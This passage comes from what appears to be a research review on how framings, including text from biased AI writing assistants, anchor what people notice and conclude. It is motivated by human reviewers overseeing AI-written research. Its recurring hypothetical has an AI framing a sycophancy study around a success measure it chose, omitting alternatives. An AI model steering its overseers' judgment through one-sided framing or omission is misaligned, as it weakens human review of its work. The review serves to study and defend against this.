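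The calculation doesn't show that 50% is the right answer. People find any explanation more likely once somebody names it, even a far-fetched one, so a colleague with ten bad ideas could lower the probability they give to better judgment without good reason. An organisation that gives its reviewers a long list of possible flaws may make them too doubtful, just as a short list may make them too confident.

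Tversky and Koehler tested whether people respond to a named possibility only because they take it as a hint from the researcher. They asked participants to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could mistake the digit for a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still totaled more than 100%.

The tendency for estimates of the parts to add up to more than the estimate of the whole is weaker when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities. But asking for frequencies doesn't eliminate the problem, since the fault-tree participants were already estimating how many delays out of 100 had each cause.

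The theory's formula implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to exactly 1. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues observed totals both above and below 1, and proposed an extension to the theory to allow for them. The exact percentages in the sycophancy example are therefore less reliable than the direction in which they moved.

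### Searching near the first solution

Participants in the fault-tree experiments were not asked to search for missing causes. An experiment with chess players suggests that reviewers can overlook what a description leaves out even when they deliberately look for alternatives.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, gave expert chess players a position that they could win in two ways. They could use a smothered mate, a pattern strong players know well, in five moves, or a less familiar solution in three. After finding the familiar solution, the players said they were looking for a better one, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. When a small change to the position made the smothered mate impossible, expert players could find the shorter win, which shows that they had the skill to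 see it and that the familiar idea had got in the way.

The players seem to have believed that they were searching widely, so a reviewer's assurance that they considered other framings is weak evidence that they did. But the players' first solution came from their own memory, while a reviewer gets the first framing from someone else's text. Chess also has an undisputed standard, because a win in three moves is shorter than a win in five. Reviewers rarely have such a clear way to rank two success measures.

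In *Design Fixation*, Jansson and Smith (1991) studied how seeing someone else's design affects a designer's own work. They asked engineering students to design things such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some students saw a sketch of an example design and others saw only the task. Those who saw the example used more of its features in their own designs, including its flaws. The coffee cup instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had them, and students who had seen it were more likely to include them. Jansson and Smith also found fixation among professional engineers.

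The students who saw no example provide an unaided baseline, which the fault-tree experiments lack because everyone in them saw a tree. The copied flaws are the most telling part of the result, because a designer may deliberately borrow a good feature to save time but is unlikely to deliberately copy something the instructions prohibit. Researchers have since run similar experiments with AI-generated examples. All of these designers were producing something, though, and a reviewer who only has to criticise the example might be less influenced by it.

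The status of an idea can matter as well as its content. Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014), in *Requirements Fixation*, gave 42 participants the same list of desired features for a software product. A randomly chosen group read that the features were "requirements" and the rest read that they were "ideas". The "requirements" group's design concepts scored significantly lower for originality.

Some of this difference may be ordinary obedience. People usually call something a requirement because they insist on it, and a designer who concentrates on meeting it is doing their job. The label becomes harmful when nobody insists on the feature. In the sycophancy example, the AI chose the score, and the company never demanded it. If the write-up calls that score "the success criterion", a reviewer may treat it as settled, but they would feel freer to suggest another if it were called "one possible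 measure". The study of the 42 designers doesn't show this, because they weren't reviewing anything, but it would be easy to test.

### The gorilla in the data

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested whether a hypothesis narrows what people notice when they analyse data. They took the idea from an experiment by Simons and Chabris in which people watched a video and counted the passes between basketball players. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked into the middle of the scene and beat their chest.

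Yanai and Lercher made up a dataset that supposedly gave the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on a particular day, with separate files for men and women. Anybody who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a gorilla waving. The researchers asked one group of students to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that they were positively correlated in men. They also asked these students whether they could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what they concluded from the data.

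Wagenmakers and Gronau reanalyse the experiment, which compared 33 students, in the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. Of the 19 students with hypotheses, 5 found the gorilla (26%), compared with 9 of the 14 without (64%). Students without a hypothesis were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to find it. Yanai and Lercher wrote that they were almost five times more likely, but their figure of 4.8 is a ratio of odds. The difference between the groups is 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 6 to 70.

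Wagenmakers and Gronau consider the evidence modest. They calculated that the data are about six times as likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as if hypotheses make no difference. For someone who started out undecided, that leaves a 14% chance of no effect. When they allowed for the possibility that a hypothesis might help people find the gorilla, the factor dropped to about three.

The students with hypotheses also had more work to do. They may have run out of time or patience before they got to plotting, in which case giving them three tedious tasks of any kind might have had the same effect. Yanai and Lercher found a hint of this among 44 students. Those with hypotheses gave up early or didn't attempt the exercise more often, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

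Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, questioned whether the gorilla experiment has anything to do with scientific discovery. They wrote that a meteorologist has no reason to care about a cloud shaped like a gorilla, and that everybody recognises a gorilla immediately, whereas a real discovery means nothing until a hypothesis explains why it matters. They also compared the experiment to a magic trick, because the researchers hid something, kept people busy and then revealed what they had missed. They mention a similar study in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla in the scans that was 48 times the size of a nodule. They think the radiologists would presumably have found it if asked to look for anything unusual.

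In *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021), Yanai and Lercher replied that they had set out to test whether hypotheses distract people, so the distraction was not a flaw in the design. They used the gorilla only to detect whether students had plotted the data, a basic step that can reveal clusters, outliers and trends that differ between groups. This answers the complaint about clouds well, but it also means that the experiment measured whether students skipped a check, not whether they missed an explanation. The closest equivalent in the sycophancy example would be a reviewer who recomputes the confidence interval but never reads any of the chatbot's conversations.

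In five preregistered experiments with more than 25,000 participants, *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that groups of people who said they had missed an unexpected object could still report some of its features. Some apparent blindness is therefore reluctance to say one saw anything. That reluctance can't explain the students who never plotted the data, because the gorilla never appeared in front of them. A reviewer can't partly notice a missing alternative either, because it isn't on the page.

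The dispute over the gorilla stems from a disagreement about whether anybody can look at data without a hypothesis. Felin and colleagues say no, because they count hunches, expectations and even statistical tools as early forms of hypothesis. Yanai and Lercher think this definition is so broad that it covers all conscious activity. They use "hypothesis" for an idea a researcher sets out to test, and argue that a researcher with plenty of background knowledge can explore productively without one.

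Both sides cite an electrical current in the heart that physiologists discovered in the 1970s and named the "funny" current because it behaved so unexpectedly. Yanai and Lercher say the researchers had not set out to test anything about this oddity. In *Data bias* (2021), Felin and colleagues, who include the heart physiologist Denis Noble, answer that the current looked odd only when compared with an existing model of heart rhythm.

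The two positions imply different advice for a reviewer. Yanai and Lercher's argument favours exploring an AI system's data with an open question before concentrating on the system's hypothesis. Felin and colleagues say the alternative to a blinding hypothesis is a better hypothesis, which would mean giving the reviewer a rival explanation to test. The gorilla experiment can't show which position is right, because every student had either the researchers' three hypotheses or none. A third group could have tested the hypothesis that somebody had fabricated the data, which would have given those students a good reason to plot it.

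## How do language-model assistants that favour one view change what users write and think?

Unlike the fixed fault trees and datasets in the experiments on omission, a language-model writing assistant can add new material while a person is still working out what to say. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues studied what happens when that material favours one side of a public issue. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants.

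In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. A control group wrote without help. Another group used an editor that offered to continue their sentences with phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. The researchers had set the editor's model, GPT-3.5, to favour standardised testing. The remaining participants read the model's arguments as a list and then wrote without its help. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

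*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group did. An average shift of half a point would result if half the people moved one step, for example from "not sure" to leaning towards yes.

The list of arguments influenced people less than the assistant did. The people who read the list are the closest match to a reviewer, who normally reads a finished text before writing anything. But the assistant also fitted each suggestion to the sentence in progress and kept offering new ones, whereas people may have skimmed the list. The experiment can't separate these advantages from the effect of writing with the assistant.

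The other experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. If someone began an essay with "In my view," the assistant might continue that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The researchers had asked for everyone's opinions weeks earlier to measure how far each person's views shifted. The views of participants who used the assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's didn't change.

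Dolan reports that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the assistant's words. Comparing this group with the whole control group is risky because its members selected themselves. However, this self-selection would most likely hide a shift, because people who disagree with an assistant tend to accept fewer of its suggestions.

### Warnings and debriefings

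In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

The team had expected the warnings to work, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation and because most participants in the first experiment hadn't noticed the bias. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

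The warnings may still have helped a little. If the 1,097 participants were divided equally among a control group, an unwarned group and the two groups that received a message, each group had about 270 people. That is probably enough to detect the effect of a warning that removed most of a half-point shift, but not one that removed a quarter of it.

The warning may have failed because it doesn't supply what the biased text leaves out. Someone who distrusts the Eighth Amendment argument against the death penalty still has to think of the case for it without help. Russo and Kolzow's results with fault trees fit this explanation. A warning that presented the strongest opposing argument might work better, since competing arguments offset each other in the framing experiments on urban growth.

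People may also keep using text they know to be distorted. In a study by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI thought the writers were more opinionated and more competent when they had used it. The writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them.

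### Latent persuasion

Williams-Ceci and colleagues were following up an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023). *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* introduced the term "latent persuasion" for a shift in users' views caused by a writing assistant that generates some opinions more often than others. The assistant makes some views easier to express, much as a default setting makes one choice easier. Unlike ordinary persuasion, this doesn't require anybody to intend it, and the assistant may have acquired its bias by accident.

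Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set either to praise or to criticise social media. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused. Five hundred judges later labelled the opinion in each sentence.

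People with an assistant were more likely than the control group to argue its side. The ratio between the groups was 2.04 for the assistant that praised social media (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30) and 2.0 for the one that criticised it (1.79 to 2.24). These are probably odds ratios, since they come from a logistic regression, which would mean that the share of sentences arguing the assistant's side less than doubled. In the control group, 28% of sentences praised social media, and doubling the odds would raise that to about 44%.

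Participants' attitudes shifted less than the opinions they wrote. In the survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant moved attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, while the opinions in the posts differed from the control group's by about 0.5. A shift of 0.2 would take a typical person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. People may therefore have written some things they didn't come to believe, although a single survey answer is also a cruder measure than a whole post.

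Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion from the assistant, shared the writing of about 25% with it, and accepted 11.5% whole. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the assistant write more than three-quarters of their post.

Paid participants might have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. To check this, Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good) and compared fast writers with slow ones. The assistant shifted the score by 0.38 among people who took less than 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, so haste explains only part of the effect. But this doesn't show that giving a reviewer more time would help, because the writers chose their own pace, and accepting suggestions is itself a way to finish faster.

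Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only 15% of them said the assistant lacked expertise. Disagreement seems to have alerted some people to the slant, but a reviewer who has no opinion yet about the right success measure wouldn't be alerted in this way.

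The split between people who agreed and disagreed is only approximate. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their prior opinions after the task, because they worried that asking before it would commit people to those opinions. By then, the assistant had already influenced what participants recalled. Williams-Ceci and colleagues reduced both problems by measuring opinions weeks in advance.

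### Why would writing with an assistant change somebody's mind?

The simplest explanation is that people learn something new from the assistant. Its suggestions may include a harm or benefit of social media that a writer had not considered, and the writer may sensibly change their mind. Some participants in a later interview study said they got new ideas from the assistant. But new information can't easily explain why the assistant had more influence than a list of its arguments. Jakesch and colleagues also expected new arguments to persuade people gradually, but found that the assistant influenced posts by roughly the same amount from the first sentence onwards. This second finding is weaker evidence, because the first sentence could already contain words or ideas from a suggestion.

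Social influence is another possible explanation. People sometimes treat computers as they treat other people, so participants might have wanted to agree with an assistant that seemed knowledgeable. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of those who agreed with the assistant said it was knowledgeable. But the researchers presented it as a tool, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to comply. If respect for the assistant were the main cause, a warning that it was biased should also have had some effect.

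Jakesch and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the assistant changes what people do and their opinions follow. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion infer one from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written three sentences praising social media may conclude that they like it. Cognitive dissonance could produce the same result if people adjust their stated opinion to match what they wrote. Both accounts fit the finding that the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many suggestions, and they would explain why a list worked less well. They less easily explain why people who accepted no suggestions also shifted, unless the assistant influenced the sentences they wrote themselves.

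Williams-Ceci also mentions biased scanning as a possible explanation, in which the assistant's viewpoint becomes easier to bring to mind. This resembles Strack and Mussweiler's account of numerical anchors, and it could affect someone who rejects every suggestion. This explanation would worry a research organisation most, because a reviewer would only have to think about the AI's framing to be influenced, without writing in its favour. Williams-Ceci says the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism.

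### From opinions to topics

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring framing in *Reactive Writers*. They analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted what people wrote into 20 topics, such as loneliness or access to information. They also interviewed 19 new participants, who each watched a replay of their own session with an opinionated assistant and described what they had been thinking.

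The interviewees said suggestions interrupted them while they were still looking for ideas. They began to ask whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen instead of what they themselves thought about social media. One had planned to write mostly about benefits but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, because the assistant's points "weren't wrong". Another reported "thinking less about the pros". They still felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

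In the logs, the topic "addiction and distraction" accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text its users produced. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about that topic by 3.97. When Bhat and colleagues counted only words that participants had typed themselves, the factor was still 1.65.

These factors probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had already written. Somebody who had started on addiction would receive more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis isn't strictly causal. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because the original researchers randomly assigned people to assistants. Users of the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and users of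 the favourable one devoted more to global connections and keeping in touch with friends and family.

Bhat and colleagues also found that people who wrote with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics. This resembles the loss of alternatives that defines anchoring on a framing, though the study's design may explain part of it. The control group included people who liked social media and people who didn't, while each assistant pushed its users toward one side, so an assisted group could cover fewer topics even if each member thought of as many as before. The posts were also only about 110 words long, so a sentence on one topic, such as addiction, left less room for others.

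Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. Two interviewees disliked what the assistant wrote and argued against it, which kept them on the topic it had introduced. A reviewer of the invented sycophancy paper could likewise write a page on why the AI's quiz questions were too easy. The criticism would be real, but the review would still centre on the quiz. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, an essay for neuroscientists, Requarth (2026) argues that spotting a bad suggestion and noticing a change in one's sense of the problem are different skills. He adds that nobody has yet followed scientists using AI in their own fields to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

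Researchers have also tested assistants that favour particular topics instead of opinions. In one experiment, 200 people introduced themselves to others using an assistant whose suggestions favoured one topic, either interests, work or hospitality. The results suggested that this may change what people choose to talk about. The US National Science Foundation's repository lists the experiment alongside *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

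### Replications, null results and duration

The two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues replicate the 2023 result with newer models and more topics, but the two teams share members. Other groups have mostly tested related effects. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues had 123 students in Bangladesh write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one the researchers had instructed to follow gender stereotypes.

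Hossain and colleagues compared the share of sentences about achievement or independence in students' plans for men and for women. The share was 11.7 percentage points higher for men when students wrote alone, 3.2 points higher with the ordinary chatbot and 24.2 points higher with the biased one. The biased chatbot changed the plans for women but had little effect on those for men. Although the students could see the full biography, they wrote less about qualities that the chatbot played down. The study did not measure whether their attitudes changed.

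In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), people wrote stories with predictive text that either followed gender stereotypes or went against them. Suggestions that went against stereotypes changed the characters in most of the stories, but suggestions that followed stereotypes made no significant difference compared with no suggestions. Writers already tended towards stereotypes, which may be why those suggestions had little effect.

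*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports no significant overall change in attitudes towards self-driving vehicles after people talked to a chatbot. Most participants' attitudes stayed the same or moved by one point. This is weak evidence against latent persuasion, because people talked to the chatbot instead of writing with it, and some versions of the chatbot adapted their position to the user's. Shifts in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average.

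Researchers don't know how long the shift lasts after people write with an assistant. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they found was probably temporary, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Experiments with chatbots have had mixed results. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that favoured either following moral rules or producing the best consequences. Right afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination towards rules and 0.98 towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have repeated answers they remembered.

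Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found a much shorter-lived effect. They asked 200 people to advise somebody facing a real dilemma, after either chatting with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or reading a fixed AI-generated text. Although the chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values, people who had chatted with them gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and it had almost disappeared by the next task.

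One effect may have lasted longer because the chatbots promoted a principle through 20 separate discussions. Even a brief shift could matter in peer review if the reviewer writes the report soon after reading the paper.

### Would a reviewer be influenced more or less?

The effect on reviewers may be smaller for several reasons. They usually read a finished write-up, and static text influenced people less than an assistant did. This protection would weaken if reviewers used an AI assistant to draft their reports. Reviewers are also expected to find fault, while the participants in these studies were students or members of the public with no reason to look for a slant. Expertise should help with factual errors, although it did not stop estate agents and lawyers from anchoring on numbers.

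The researchers also made their assistants unusually one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view. An AI system that writes up a study may have a weaker preference or none. Ordinary models have tendencies of their own, but these vary. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) shows that a model asked to help with social media posts can shift the opinions in them towards support for a proposal. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), by contrast, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among those without one.

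Research write-ups may rarely have a strong slant in opinion, but it isn't rare for them to omit something completely. In the 2023 experiment, the critical assistant occasionally offered a balanced sentence, and all the participants could draw on their own experience of social media. The AI's paper on sycophancy never mentions stubbornness, and the reviewer knows the retrained chatbot only through the paper. This is one reason to expect a larger effect on reviewers. Another is repeated exposure. The participants used an assistant once, while a reviewer might read dozens of papers by the same system and come to think of its usual success measure as the normal one.

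It is less clear whether reviewers' lack of a settled opinion about a new study would make them easier to influence. Self-perception theory implies that it would. But *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), in which Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a biased chatbot, found similar results in the full sample and among participants who knew nothing about the topic beforehand.

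The largest gap in applying these studies to reviewers is that nearly all of them measured opinions or the content of a text, which doesn't show whether people stopped considering an alternative. Somebody could move half a point towards banning the death penalty and still be able to list every argument for keeping it. A reviewer could also keep the same opinion of a paper but stop considering a better question. Researchers could test for this by asking people to list every relevant consideration after they finish writing, then comparing the lists with those of people who wrote without an assistant.

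## Does AI help in formulating a problem narrow the search that follows?

In experiments on strategy and design, people often have to list every option or framing they can think of. These lists can show whether AI help changed what people considered as well as what they concluded. The most relevant experiment is a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, reported in *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. The trial tested whether the effect of a language model depends on when people start using it.

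### More options, less focus

Kim, Lin and Wu (2024), in *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*, registered what is probably the same trial, since the school, the kind of students and the design all match. Students read a short case about a company with falling profits, identified possible causes, listed the company's strategic options and picked the best one. A computer assigned each student to one of three groups:

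- The no-AI group did everything alone.
- The options-only group identified the causes alone and then used a language model to develop options.
- The full-help group used the model for both the causes and the options.

Students with AI help produced more alternatives. Their strategic focus fell only if they had also used the model to formulate the problem.

The working paper's abstract doesn't define strategic focus. The closest registered outcome is the number or share of a student's options that were strategic rather than operational. Two coders who didn't know the student's group were to classify the options. For a company with falling profits, leaving a market would presumably count as strategic, and renegotiating a delivery contract as operational.

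The loss of focus could be a drop in the number of strategic options or only in their share. Suppose a student working alone lists six options, four of them strategic, and a student with AI help lists ten, also with four strategic ones. The share falls from 67% to 40%, but the second student has considered just as many strategic options. If the number had dropped from four to two, the AI's help would have displaced strategic options. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so either could have happened. Longer lists can't be the whole explanation, though, because the options-only group also had AI help with its list and showed no such loss of focus.

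### An explanation found after the fact

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* proposes that the model shaped how students understood the problem, and that this understanding anchored their later search. For instance, if the model attributed falling profits to high delivery costs, a student might list many ways to cut those costs but never ask whether the company should be in that market.

The researchers reached this account by "an abductive approach", reasoning back from the result to the explanation that seemed to fit it best. The registration contains no hypothesis about anchoring. The account may still be right, but the data that suggested it can't also serve as an independent test of it.

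Kim and colleagues registered the trial on the day it began and planned for 336 students, 31 more than the working paper reports. They listed about ten primary outcomes, such as the length and depth of the problem statement, whether the options excluded one another, and whether the student preferred to continue, exit or expand. If AI had no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, at least one would still look significant at the usual 5% level about 40% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because the trial's outcomes overlap and it compares three groups. Still, the result for strategic focus is hard to judge without the other results. One of the other outcomes, the breadth of the problem statement, would show directly whether the model narrowed students' view of the problem, but the abstract doesn't report it.

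Another explanation is that the full-help group, which used the model for more of the task, may have done less thinking of its own at every stage. A group with AI help only for the causes would have separated the timing of the help from the amount. The model may also have correctly identified the company's troubles as operational. The students would then have had good reason to follow it, and their lower focus would be a sign of learning. The registration mentions peer ratings of option quality as a secondary outcome, to be collected if the budget allowed, and these would help distinguish learning from anchoring.

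A stronger test would give students different formulations of the same case, some written by people and some by AI, and check whether their options followed the one they received. If the human-written formulations had the same effect, the risk would come from starting with anyone else's view of the problem.

Like the full-help group, a reviewer of AI research sees the AI's formulation of the problem before developing their own. In the invented sycophancy paper, the AI defined the company's problem as a chatbot that gives in to objections. That framing invites suggestions for other ways to train the chatbot. Someone who started with the complaints might have asked whether it should be advising people in a crisis at all. But the comparison is limited, because the students were producing options with a tool they could question, while a reviewer judges a finished argument.

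### Designers who reframed problems with GPT-4o

If AI can narrow a person's view of a problem, it might also help them replace a poor view with a better one, which designers call "problem reframing". A standard example is an office lift that employees find too slow but that engineers can't safely speed up. A designer might decide that the real problem is the frustration of waiting, and improve the waiting area.

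Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, tested whether GPT-4o helps designers reframe problems. They gave each of 280 designers one of three problems, such as an office where the staff like to have lunch together but are now too many to agree on a place. Some designers worked without AI. The others used the model in one of three ways. In the direct approach, they pressed a button to get finished frames. In the structured approach, the model also produced intermediate material, such as a list of stakeholders, based on a nine-step method by the design researcher Kees Dorst. In the free-form approach, they talked to ChatGPT however they liked.

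Each designer submitted the two frames they considered most novel and useful and chose a favourite. Fifteen designers who had done well on a quiz about reframing rated the favourites without knowing how the frames had been made. Their ratings of novelty and usefulness did not differ significantly between frames made with and without AI, or among the four conditions. Of the 218 designers who used the model, 93 reported difficulty building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't novel.

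The paper's title is apt, but the conclusion that AI has "no benefit" goes further than the data. Shin and colleagues had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but could have missed a small one. They also excluded 176 of the 456 people they recruited, including those in the AI conditions who hadn't used the AI. Designers who ignore an AI may differ from those who use it, and the researchers had no way to remove the equivalent people from the group that worked alone.

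Among designers who used AI, those who understood reframing well produced frames about 12.5% more novel than those who didn't. Shin and colleagues conclude that AI widened the gap in competence and suggest that novices may have accepted the model's first suggestions. But they didn't observe how novices used those suggestions. They also had only 62 designers working alone, so they could easily have missed a similar gap in that group.

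The main limitation for the question of anchoring is that the experts rated one favourite frame from each designer and judged its novelty against the original problem description, not against other designers' frames. If 40 designers had all suggested turning the choice of lunch spot into a game, each could have received a high score. The ratings therefore can't show whether AI reduced the range of frames that designers considered or that the group produced. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that asking for the best frames may have encouraged people to discard weak ones instead of exploring more widely.

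### When AI widens the problem

Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, argue for using AI in problem finding, which they define as discovering a problem and then defining it. People can consider only a few possibilities at once, and they often impose constraints that the problem doesn't contain. Sabbah and Li argue that a language model can search more widely and offer alternative framings. They also warn of bias, invented facts and over-reliance, and recommend a structured division of work between person and model. The paper is conceptual, illustrated with one case in product development and one in social innovation. It explains how AI could widen a problem but doesn't measure how often it does.

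Few studies have used AI to help formulate a problem. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies, of which 59 included a stage for defining the scope of the task, but only a few used a model at that stage. In one, the model asked clarifying questions or proposed alternative scopes based on the literature. In another, it turned the user's research question into a revised problem statement. Several proposed scopes give a person something to compare, whereas a single polished statement may discourage them from looking further.

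*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* provides the best experimental evidence that AI can broaden people's view of a problem. In the experiment, 348 people with experience of strategic decisions watched pitch videos from two startups, listed the pros and cons of each, and predicted which would be more successful. The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories, such as market size, costs and value to the customer, and counted how many categories each person covered for each startup, for a combined maximum of 20.

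| Condition | Categories covered | Points per category | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, no AI | 4.10 | 2.39 | 62% |
| No time limit, with AI | 9.42 | 1.59 | 66% |
| Time limit, no AI | 3.23 | 2.43 | 54% |
| Time limit, with AI | 4.15 | 1.48 | 65% |

With unlimited time, people who used the chatbot covered more than twice as many categories as people working alone. Matters other than the customer, such as costs and competition, made up 42% of their points, compared with 17% for those working alone.

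However, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give pros and cons along the same criteria they later used to measure breadth. The experiment therefore shows that AI can pass a broad human framework on to its users, but a model that chooses its own criteria might cover fewer. In the invented example, the AI chose the success measure itself, and nobody had told it to consider stubbornness.

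It's also unclear how fully people absorbed the extra points. Those who used AI felt less ownership of their lists, reported more information overload, and later remembered slightly fewer of the points they had written themselves. Their predictions weren't significantly better, but there could still have been a useful improvement. Under time pressure, the difference was about 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 25. The study also used only one pair of startups, so the results are only weak evidence on whether broader lists generally lead to better predictions.

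### Fixation on AI-generated examples

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, describe how AI could increase fixation in two steps. A model tends to produce typical ideas, and reading them makes it harder for a person to think of other ideas. They connect the second step to part-list cuing, a finding from memory research that showing people some items from a list can make the rest harder to recall.

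The first step is well supported. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to be less diverse than ideas from separate people, and that a model's early ideas constrain its later ones. Sun (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, found fixation in both text-generating and image-generating models. An organisation that asks a second AI session for alternatives to the first session's framing may therefore get a variation on the same idea. In the sycophancy example, five sessions might each propose a version of the quiz.

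Experiments on the second step disagree, as *Inkspire* (2025) notes in reviewing work on generative AI and design fixation. The strongest evidence that AI can reduce fixation is in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*. In a laboratory experiment, students of design and other subjects produced more creative work with generative AI at the ideas stage, and video analysis suggested that they were less fixated. When the design students turned their ideas into finished designs, they took 57% longer with AI than without it, and their work was no more creative. A field experiment with professional designers also found more creativity at the ideas stage and inefficiency later.

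These designers already had a specific task. AI may help people find more solutions to a problem they have been given while making them less likely to question the problem. The INSEAD trial is consistent with this, since AI help with options alone didn't reduce focus, but neither experiment tested the idea directly.

Other experiments suggest that AI's ideas can help individuals while reducing variety across the group. According to Shin and colleagues, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that a model's ideas made stories by less creative writers 6.3% more novel and 10.7% more useful, but didn't significantly improve those of more creative writers. De Freitas and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that widespread use of AI narrows the range of ideas people explore collectively. A similar trade-off occurs in design contests without AI, where designers who can see the leading entries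 submit better but less original work, on average, than those who can't. A reviewer who never saw the AI's framing might likewise miss good ideas as well as bad ones.

How polished an example looks may matter too. Shin and colleagues mention evidence that people fixate on AI output because it looks so polished, and *Inkspire* explores showing designers rougher versions of AI-generated images to encourage new ideas. AI research write-ups are also highly polished, so it would be worth testing whether reviewers raise more alternatives after reading a rough outline of a study than after reading the full write-up.

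Telling people to think more broadly may not be enough. De Freitas and colleagues report an experiment by Deng and others in which instructions to make ideas bolder and more distinct substantially increased the diversity of a model's ideas but had almost no effect on the diversity of people's ideas.

### Research questions rewritten in a classroom

The INSEAD students were analysing a business case. In *Observing the Conduct of Systematic Reviews with Generative AI Support*, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) watched ten doctoral students in software engineering use AI to formulate research. These students worked in three groups and spent a day piloting systematic reviews, which use fixed rules to find and assess all the studies on a question. The rules set out which studies to include and exclude, so they determine what evidence the review's readers see.

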